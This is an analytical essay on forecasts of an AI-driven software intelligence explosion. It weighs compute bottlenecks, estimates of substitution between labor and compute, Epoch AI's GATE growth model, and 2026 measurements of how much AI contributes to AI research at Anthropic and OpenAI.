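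All of this is consistent with a compute bottleneck, but other explanations fit nearly as well. Money and talent entered AI at the same time as chips, and good researchers go where the chips are. Patel doubted that the link between compute and progress was causal, because some companies had beaten better-resourced rivals. OpenAI's founders had worried in emails about how much more compute Google DeepMind had, yet OpenAI overtook it. He thought Anthropic was now doing something similar to OpenAI. Kokotajlo made the same argument to Patel, saying that small companies with a clear vision had beaten big ones while running fewer experiments.

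Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck. A company with a dysfunctional culture wastes its chips, so a better-run rival can win with fewer of them, but that doesn't show how far good management could go on a fixed supply. He compared a well-run company in that position to an army with excellent generals and 100 soldiers. His reply answers Patel's examples, because OpenAI's compute was growing quickly while it overtook DeepMind. But it also weakens Besiroglu's evidence, since there is no recorded case of labor growing a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed.

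Patel gave another reason to doubt that a million AI researchers would help much. Friends at AI companies had told him that only 20 to 30 people worked on a laboratory's core pre-training team. He asked why, if numbers mattered, Google didn't move its best people from everywhere else onto the problem. Kokotajlo agreed that adding researchers in parallel brings steeply diminishing returns, and said the forecast already assumed this. The scenario's AI researchers think 20 to 90 times as fast as people, but he said that by the end more speed barely helps either. Research taste and compute still matter, so his disagreement with Erdil is mainly about how much more progress better taste can get from the same experiments.

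When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high", because reaching AGI with so little compute would require a lot of software progress. Lifland made a similar point about early and late superhuman coders. The two sides therefore disagree about a software-only singularity partly because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

### A thirtieth of the compute

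The multiplier of 25 rests partly on informal polls in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much their work would slow with less compute. Patel first told Erdil and Besiroglu that researchers with a thirtieth of the compute would make a third of their usual progress, then that with a tenth of the compute their progress would fall by a third. *Takeoff Forecast* gives 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute, which matches neither version.

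If progress is proportional to some power of compute, each version gives an exponent:

- A third of the progress on a thirtieth of the compute gives ln(3) ÷ ln(30), or 0.32.
- A loss of one third on a tenth of the compute gives ln(1.5) ÷ ln(10), or 0.18.
- The published 40% on a tenth of the compute gives ln(2.5) ÷ ln(10), or 0.40.

If the exponent on compute is 0.32 and doubling both compute and labor doubles research output, the exponent on labor is 0.68. Making everyone 30 times as fast would then speed up research tenfold.

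Ho and Whitfill got a much larger compute exponent from what AI companies spend. In a competitive market, a company that keeps its costs down spends on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. They estimated that compute makes up 59 to 75% of research spending, and used two thirds as the exponent. Multiplying their estimate of r for language models, 1.89, by the remaining third for labor lowers it to 0.63. With the exponent of 0.32, r is about 1.3, and with the published 0.40 it is 1.1, so progress could still accelerate. The dividing line, where r equals 1, is a compute exponent of 0.47, which lies between the researchers' answers and the estimate from company budgets.

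Researchers' estimates and spending shares are both not very good evidence of how much compute matters. Erdil thought that a researcher imagining a smaller budget would still benefit from discoveries made by others with full budgets, and that nobody had seen what happens when a whole industry has one-thirtieth of the compute. Besiroglu added that researchers tend to exaggerate the role of ideas, partly because an elegant theory impresses reviewers. Spending shares measure the value of compute only if companies are buying the right amounts, and the market for AI chips is far from competitive.

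The answers also fit several values of σ. With the ρ of −0.4 from the manufacturing study, the researchers' answer of a third fits if compute has a weight of 0.19 instead of one half, which raises the ceiling from 6 to about 60. With the published 40%, the weight is 0.29 and the ceiling is a little over 20. Either ceiling would allow a very large speed-up, but not the 250-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superintelligent AI researcher.

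### How far can estimates from factories stretch?

Davidson argued that estimates like Oberfield and Raval's are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also mostly measure effects within a year or so. In the short run, new workers in a factory get in one another's way, but over time the owners reorganize the factory around them. Charles Jones, whose growth model both sides use to define r, has suggested that this is why σ looks close to 1 in the long run. Davidson thought fast-thinking AIs might manage such a reorganization in days or weeks.

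Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, while an intelligence explosion would bring smarter and faster workers as well. Davidson cited an early version of Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. The published forecast used 2.5 for the same change. Even 2.5 would be a gain from better labor with the same compute. But the formula can already count a better researcher as more labor, so better labor alone does not remove the ceiling.

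He also thought the economists' estimates implied ceilings that were too low. He found a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, and speed up every part of the code, while a washing machine factory has far fewer such options. A company could also pursue several ways of improving AI at once and focus on whichever needed the least compute. This is a reasonable objection to copying numbers from manufacturing, but the figures of 10 and 30 came from his own reasoning and from talking to AI researchers, so Besiroglu's complaint about what researchers believe could also apply to them.

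Davidson's best guess for ρ was between −0.2 and 0. He concluded that compute was unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because predictions across that range differ little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests that they diverge somewhat earlier, since 1,000 times the labor makes research 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, and put the chance of one at 10 to 40%. He said he was not sure how much he really disagreed with Epoch AI. Erdil's 10% is not directly comparable, because it was for a much smaller event and had a deadline.

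### Cheaper experiments

One of Davidson's objections is that compute matters to research only because experiments run on it. If better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on its chips, it may also let the company run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double together, so the condition for an explosion goes back to r above 1, whatever σ is.

This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic can say that they learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest models, for instance ones that use a hundredth of the compute of the main training run. Companies use efficiency gains to build better models, so the experiments worth running would keep needing as much compute as before. On this view, progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on the ratio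 of its research compute to its training compute. Better algorithms make both more effective by the same proportion, so the number of experiments doesn't change.

Davidson replied that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. A commenter on his post pointed out that the number of experiments may not have fallen at any single company. A company that uses 100 times as much compute on each model could still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size, using half as much compute as the model itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture a leading company working in roughly this way, testing each idea at a tiny scale, then a small one, and trying a few of the successful ideas at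 larger scales.

Another commenter argued that history rules out a low σ for raw compute. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight factors of ten, and research labor by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labor would now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would hardly help, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Davidson found this argument fairly compelling, but weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, since their number has changed much less.

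For the near-frontier version, the same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think ten times as slowly as people and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median one. That company would surely make progress much more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a staff that thinks ten times as fast as OpenAI's should make progress much faster, unless the benefit of better labor runs out at exactly the human level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a devastating one. A defender could reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, while researchers at today's companies complain of having too few.

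### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ inside AI companies instead of using estimates from manufacturing. When employees become more expensive relative to compute, a company tends to use more compute per employee. If the relative price of employees doubles and compute per employee also doubles, σ is 1. If compute per employee more than doubles, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes.

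They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and based chip prices on rental rates. For staff pay, they used DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts in some years and filled in the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated compute per employee from the training compute of each company's published models.

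Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 with research compute as the input, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. They then added the size of training runs to the regression, so that the input was near-frontier experiments, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, adding labor without adding near-frontier experiments brings no progress.

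| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew so quickly. Spending a growing share on an input that is becoming more expensive suggests that nothing else can replace it.

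The authors say their robustness checks all gave similar results, but calculating chip prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, so even the optimistic version does not always point to substitutes.

The second estimate has a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every company and every year, so they could learn little from it about how companies substitute for such experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. They do not choose between the two versions, but they note that adding training compute should have made no difference if the first were right, and that the data for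 the first are better. The answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and their data cannot settle that.

### Improvements that only work at scale

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, separates algorithmic improvements that help models of every size from those that help only large ones. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to help little when researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, but it became important once models were large enough for memory to run short.

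His team trained a model of about 165 million parameters, a ninth the size of the full GPT-2, with and without several improvements. Three that work at any scale, including layer normalization and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, together gave the same result as 3.5 times as much compute. The team's review of earlier research suggested that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times, but only with a large amount of compute. Josephson estimated that improvements that need a large amount of compute account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

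That percentage understates how useful the small-scale improvements are, because gains multiply. Counted in doublings, a gain of 3.5 times combined with one of 10 to 50 times accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total progress. On the same measure, the larger set of tests by Gundlach and colleagues gives only about a tenth. Josephson's tests also used a single small model and covered only pre-training, so they don't measure gains from reinforcement learning, where AI companies have made much of their recent progress.

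FlashAttention is also on Besiroglu's list of innovations that were about using hardware better, yet by Josephson's test it helps at small scale. So an improvement can make better use of compute without needing much compute to discover, which weakens that part of Besiroglu's case.

Josephson accepted Davidson's point that companies rarely need experiments as large as their biggest models. But he thought that even the experiments leading laboratories call small, run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, were large enough to reveal improvements that a university would miss. DeepSeek's experience gives some support to both views. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on better chips. The methods that helped DeepSeek most were ones that work best at scale. It found them with limited hardware, although 2.8 million chip-hours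 is still a lot of compute. A leading AI company's fixed stock of chips would probably be large enough to test most ideas that matter at its present scale. It is harder to say how many of those ideas would be left to find after automated researchers had searched for a year or two.

### What an experiment would have to measure

Besides their experiment with random compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill suggested testing systematically whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, near-frontier experiments matter less and σ is effectively higher. But only a company that can afford a frontier training run can check whether the algorithms work at that scale.

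Some of the evidence may already exist. Besiroglu told Patel that some laboratories run several pre-training teams with different numbers of people and amounts of compute, but that as far as he knew, they had not published any of the results. Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomized trials to measure σ.

Besiroglu did not expect even the laboratories' results to change his mind much, because companies rarely let one input get far ahead of the other. Even with 30 times as much labor and equal weights, the formula predicts that research goes 3.2 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, 4.1 times as fast if it is −0.2, and 5.5 times as fast if it is 0. An experiment would have to tell these speeds apart, and nobody in the field measures research progress precisely. With unlimited labor, research could go at most 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 32 times as fast if it is −0.2, with no limit if it is 0.

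## Will AI research be automated before the rest of remote work, or along with it?

The returns to research and the supply of compute matter only once AI can do a researcher's job. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to happen while much other remote work is still beyond AI. Erdil expects AI to become capable of both at about the same time. If he is right, automated researchers will arrive too late to greatly speed up the automation of remote work. Much of the gap between the two sides' forecasts comes from this disagreement about order.

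### What research adds to growth

The leaders of several AI companies expect AI to change the economy mainly by speeding up science. Erdil and Barnett dispute this in their 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starting with how much research has contributed so far. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and about the same amount to public research, or roughly a fifth in total. About half came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment per worker. The rest came from sources such as better management and practice on the job.

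They also compare the effects of increasing labor and research. Labor has an elasticity of about 0.6, so ten times as much labor would raise output fourfold (10^0.6). They think the elasticity of research is about a fifth of that, so ten times as much research would raise output by about 30%. Even if research caused all productivity growth, they estimate its elasticity would be 0.3, and ten times as much research would only double output. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor.

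The estimate of a fifth is probably too low. In standard growth theory, firms buy more equipment partly because better technology makes it more profitable, and crediting research with that equipment would raise research's share to about a third. Most growth would still come from elsewhere. But these figures compare how much each kind of automation is worth, and the more valuable kind could still come second. An AI company may automate its own research first because of what that lets it build next. So Erdil and Barnett also need to show that AI will not master research early.

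### How special is a researcher's job?

They looked at 14 tasks that a US survey of occupations lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do six of them with abstract reasoning alone, which they take to include writing, coding and mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The most important task was following safety procedures with toxic materials. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations and found that much of the work involved handling physical things or acting independently on a computer.

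This is a good reason to doubt that AI will automate science in general before office work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will automate AI research early, because AI researchers work at a computer and don't handle toxic materials.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Close Are We to AGI*, Erdil said he was not sure anyone could automate AI research without also automating much of the economy, or at least its remote part. His argument rests on how messy the research is. In an April 2025 essay, he wrote that reducing the job to writing code and interpreting experiments leaves out most of its detail. Besiroglu told Patel that models did well on problems neatly separated from their context but were much worse at seeing which line of work would make a bigger advance possible later. An AI that could do that, work with colleagues and keep a long project on course would have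 most of the skills that other remote jobs require.

The gap between tasks and jobs exists in research too. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers forecast when AI would be able to do several of his own tasks, including rebuilding an interactive website. He added that the forecasts did not mean he expected to lose his job by early 2029.

### Why an AI company might start with itself

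Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to automate their own research early, partly because they have so much data on it. A company that wants to build an AI accountant needs to get records from other firms, learn how those firms work, and persuade them to buy the result. For its own research, it already has the code, the logs of past experiments and people who can judge the results. It can also reorganize the work to suit the AI, so it does not need a drop-in replacement for each researcher. And it can start using the AI immediately, without finding a customer.

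The number of people AI would have to match is also small. Davidson says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top researchers behind the biggest advances in AI may number only in the "double digits". Millions of automated researchers would then be doing work that fewer than 100 people do now.

Erdil conceded part of this on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The host asked whether companies would automate machine-learning research first, since it is some of the best-paid work. Erdil said they would, if AI were equally good at every job. He estimated that the world's AI chips could match perhaps 10 million brains, compared with a population of some 10 billion people, so companies would have to use their AI where it earned the most. An AI company also keeps more of the value of its own software research than it would of a discovery in biology.

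So even if AI became able to do every remote job on the same day, AI companies would probably use it on their own research first. The remaining dispute is whether AI will also become able to do that research before it can do other remote work. The tests of 2026 support the view that coding comes first, but they don't show that the rest of AI research will come next, ahead of other remote jobs, because AI is still poor at choosing research ideas.

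Patel has moved only partway toward the AI 2027 view. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said he had long doubted that superintelligence would follow within a year or so of human-level AI. He thought progress depended heavily on more compute and on data from human experts, which automated researchers could not easily supply.

### Growth above 30% a year

Erdil and Besiroglu do expect explosive growth, but across the whole economy. They think growth could exceed 30% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. At 30%, the economy would double in about two years and eight months. Erdil told Patel that China's boom around the early 2000s gives some idea of what this would be like, though it was slower than the growth he and Besiroglu have in mind. China built factories very quickly, but its workforce did not grow nearly as fast.

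Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, while AI could let it build both. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three reasons why this could produce explosive growth.

- A larger economy also produces more ideas. If doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and better technology adds something on top, each round of reinvestment yields more than the last and growth speeds up.
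- Growth could be explosive even without new ideas. Suppose an AI worker costs $100,000, including its chip and equipment, and does work worth $60,000 a year. An economy made up of such workers that reinvested half its output would grow 30% a year.
- A burst of automation could raise output so much that growth is explosive for a while. A tenfold increase over eight years comes to 33% a year, even if growth then stops.

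The second argument depends heavily on how cheap and durable the AI workers are. If a fifth of them wore out every year, growth in the example would fall from 30% to 10%.

Erdil expects broad automation and doubts a software explosion because one scarce input can hold back all the others. Patel asked whether AI could instead start small, with a new Shenzhen in the desert where robot factories build more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity. But he thought growing inside the existing economy would be more efficient, because chipmaking relies on suppliers all over the world and wide use of AI produces data for training it. He granted that such a loop could work at a much smaller scale than the world economy. A company or government in a race might well choose the smaller loop if it were quicker.

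### The GATE model

Epoch AI turned this argument into a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), described in *GATE* (2025). According to Epoch AI's documentation, Erdil started the project, Besiroglu coordinated it and Barnett contributed to it.

Its central quantity is effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips. The more of it goes into the largest training run, the more tasks AI can do:

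share of tasks AI can do = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(T ÷ C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks AI can do already, C is the effective compute of the largest training run, C₀ is the level at which further automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can do everything. The FLOP gap is the number of factors of ten between C₀ and T. Erdil gave the default value of T as 10³⁶. If the gap were ten factors of ten, automation would begin at 10²⁶, and every tenfold increase after that would add a tenth of the tasks that were left at the start. Running a model with 100 times as much inference compute has roughly the same effect as using 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

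The rest of the compute runs digital workers. The number of digital workers on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to do one person's share of it. They work alongside people and machines to produce output. An imaginary planner divides the output among consumption, chips, research into chips and software, and other capital to maximize people's consumption over time. As more chips and better software raise effective compute, AI can do more tasks, output rises, and the planner has more to reinvest. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow this process. The default value of ρ between tasks is −0.65, so σ is about 0.6 and AI's work cannot easily make up for a shortage of human work.

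GATE still produces very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and above 30% a year at 50 to 70%. They then added three brakes:

- AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.
- Investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate.
- Workers who lose a task to AI cannot move to another.

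With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around when AI could do everything. Erdil said that with the default settings, full automation comes in 10 to 15 years. That is earlier than his own date for remote work alone, even though it includes physical work.

The model's short-term results are far from reality. By default, it has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, while actual spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as likely that the model leaves out something investors can see. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, notes that it treats AI without a body as a perfect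 substitute for people even in tasks that would need a robot. The model also doesn't treat training data, which Mechanize's founders consider scarce, as a separate input, and no new kinds of work appear in it as AI takes over the old ones. However, it also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth slower than it would otherwise be.

None of this tests whether AI research will be automated before other work, because GATE assumes that it won't be. Erdil explained that the model treats the production of ideas like the production of everything else in the economy, so AI cannot take over research ahead of other work. Potlogea and Ho add that a software intelligence explosion is not really possible in the model, since software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. GATE therefore shows that growth could accelerate without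 research being automated first, but it provides no evidence about whether research will be.

Greenblatt reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and thought it showed better than earlier models how money earned by AI pays for more chip factories. Lifland, in a reply to critics of the AI 2027 forecasts, said he disagreed to some extent with GATE's whole framework, not just its settings. He also denied that his own model assumes a software explosion, noting that many of its simulations do not contain one.

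### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt argues that Erdil's picture leaves out AIs that are much faster and smarter than people. He expects that technology would advance much more slowly in a civilization where the smartest person was only as able as today's median person and everybody thought 50 times more slowly. If so, technology should advance much faster with hundreds of thousands of AIs that think 50 times as fast as people and are as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. Their speed alone would let them do the work of more than 10 million people.

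Another researcher replied that Erdil may not disagree. Erdil claimed that AIs would not be much faster or smarter than people when they first automate remote work, and he does expect growth to explode after that. Greenblatt answered that companies do not have to use the same form of AI everywhere. They can already pay more to run a model over ten times as fast, and they would do this first where speed is most valuable, as in AI research. By the time they automated the last ordinary office job, the AIs would probably be far beyond human ability.

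This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will spread through the economy as something like an ordinary remote worker. Greenblatt acknowledged that it is not decisive, because a few very fast sectors may still have to wait for the rest of the economy. His objection therefore depends on how easily better thinking can replace chips, experiments and factories.

### Two years after AI takes over coding

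Suppose an AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone on the same day in both accounts. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, research then goes about five times as fast, and the multiplier keeps rising.

On Erdil's assumptions, the gain is much smaller. Suppose researchers spent half their time on coding before it was automated, so each can now do twice as much of everything else. With equal weights on labor and compute, and ρ at −0.4 between them, research goes about 1.4 times as fast. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software would normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 340-fold in two years instead of 144-fold. By GATE's rule, with a gap of ten orders of magnitude, AI becomes able to do another 25% of tasks in that time instead of 22%.

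| Time since AI took over coding | Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario | Calculation from Erdil's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Research 5 times as fast | Research about 1.4 times as fast |
| 5 months | AI matches the best human researcher | People still choose the experiments |
| 9 months | Superintelligence | Slightly ahead of the previous trend |
| 2 years | AI has been able to do all remote work for over a year | AI able to do about a quarter more tasks |

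Most of the difference comes from the first row. If research stayed five times as fast for the whole two years, effective compute would grow nearly a millionfold, and by the same rule AI could do another 60% of tasks. So someone who accepts GATE's gradual path from compute to automation can still expect most work to become automatable within two years, if automated coding speeds up research as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland think.

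Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion about AI well before AI transforms science or economic growth. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, most office workers would still have their jobs when OpenBrain's AIs overtook its best researchers.

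## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The two sides differ widely on how much automated coding would speed up research. By 2026 AI had taken over enough of the coding for companies to publish figures on the share of code that AI writes and the share of research that AI leads. Neither measures how fast AI is improving, which is what a software intelligence explosion would change. An AI company could leave all its coding to AI and still improve its models at the old pace if something other than code limited its progress.

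### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

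The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

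Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for four years. People also have to review Claude's code, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck. Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objected that the company had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. Wiblin doubts that even instant, unlimited code would necessarily double the speed of research.

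In a more direct test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up a real training run.

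METR's results on code that people had already improved are less impressive. It had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but few more after the first few thousand dollars. People kept finding them, at about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits Redwood Research's finding that agents are weak once the obvious improvements are gone.

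### Who leads the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

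According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

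Even an accurate share of tasks led by AI would be hard to convert into a speedup. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks a month without AI, then keeps doing those and has AI lead 35 extra ones that were never worth a person's time. AI now leads 26% of the tasks (35 ÷ 135), but the original work goes no faster. If AI had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, the index could still be 26%, but the team would have more time for the rest.

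Anthropic also ran about 30,000 agents at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder requires 30 agents for every human research engineer, so 30,000 would be enough for a company with 1,000 such engineers, though the agents are not yet as capable as the definition requires.

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in real research sessions. It showed Claude the work leading up to 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This sample favoured the models, because it included only moments where the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the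 models did better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time, which is worse than the researchers.

Newer preliminary findings from P-Zero Research, cited by one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, are more favorable to AI. In them, Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on tasks whose answers can be verified. Many of a laboratory's most important decisions don't have verifiable answers.

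In April, Anthropic let Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

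OpenAI similarly announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. These interventions take up some of the time the system is supposed to save researchers.

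### How fast AI is improving

The best single measure of the pace of AI progress is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Wiblin says progress became two to three times faster, beginning with the first reasoning models in September 2024, but adds that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller speedup.

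AI-written code can't explain that change, because Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code when it happened. The pace also changed little afterwards, as Claude's share rose above 80%. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167, a rate of about 16 points a year.

For a few months in 2026, AI progress seemed to have sped up. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview brought about six months of progress in three. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought an acceleration was possible, but noted that this was one data point and might reflect an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's next model, two months later, was back on the old trend, even though the company's staff had been using Mythos Preview heavily in their research. Wiblin thinks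 the jump came from the model's size, since it is rumored to have about five times as many parameters as the models before it. Two months is a short time for a model to affect research, so the return to trend is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

METR's time horizons have also been lengthening faster, but they cover only software work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but improves more slowly at other work. That would be enough for a software intelligence explosion, but it would not bring full automation of remote work much closer unless the gains spread to other kinds of work.

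### Two loops and a threshold

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. They describe each link in the process with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%.

One loop runs from algorithms straight back to algorithms, because each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, runs through the AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities of its two links, and progress accelerates if

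strength of the direct loop + strength of the core loop > 1.

In an invented example, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.8%. The core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct loop adds 0.3, the total is 0.7, and progress slows once staff and chips stop growing, even though AI is helping to improve itself throughout.

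To estimate the real total, the authors rearranged the condition into three factors:

- The returns to research, r, come to about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year.
- Capability rises by about 4.5 index points when training compute doubles. The authors assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
- The effect of more capable AI on research effort is the factor that nobody has measured well.

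When r is 1, a company that has doubled its algorithmic efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep up the same pace. The 4.5 points it has gained must therefore make its AI useful enough to double that effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

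The authors' baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code at a time when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff are right that they now produce four times as much, their output has doubled every eight points, or risen by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would require about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. The authors conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

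Their result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use, and they list several alternatives. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate if the rest of their calculation stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at the largest scale | 18% |
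| 3-fold (used by the authors) | Pre-training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

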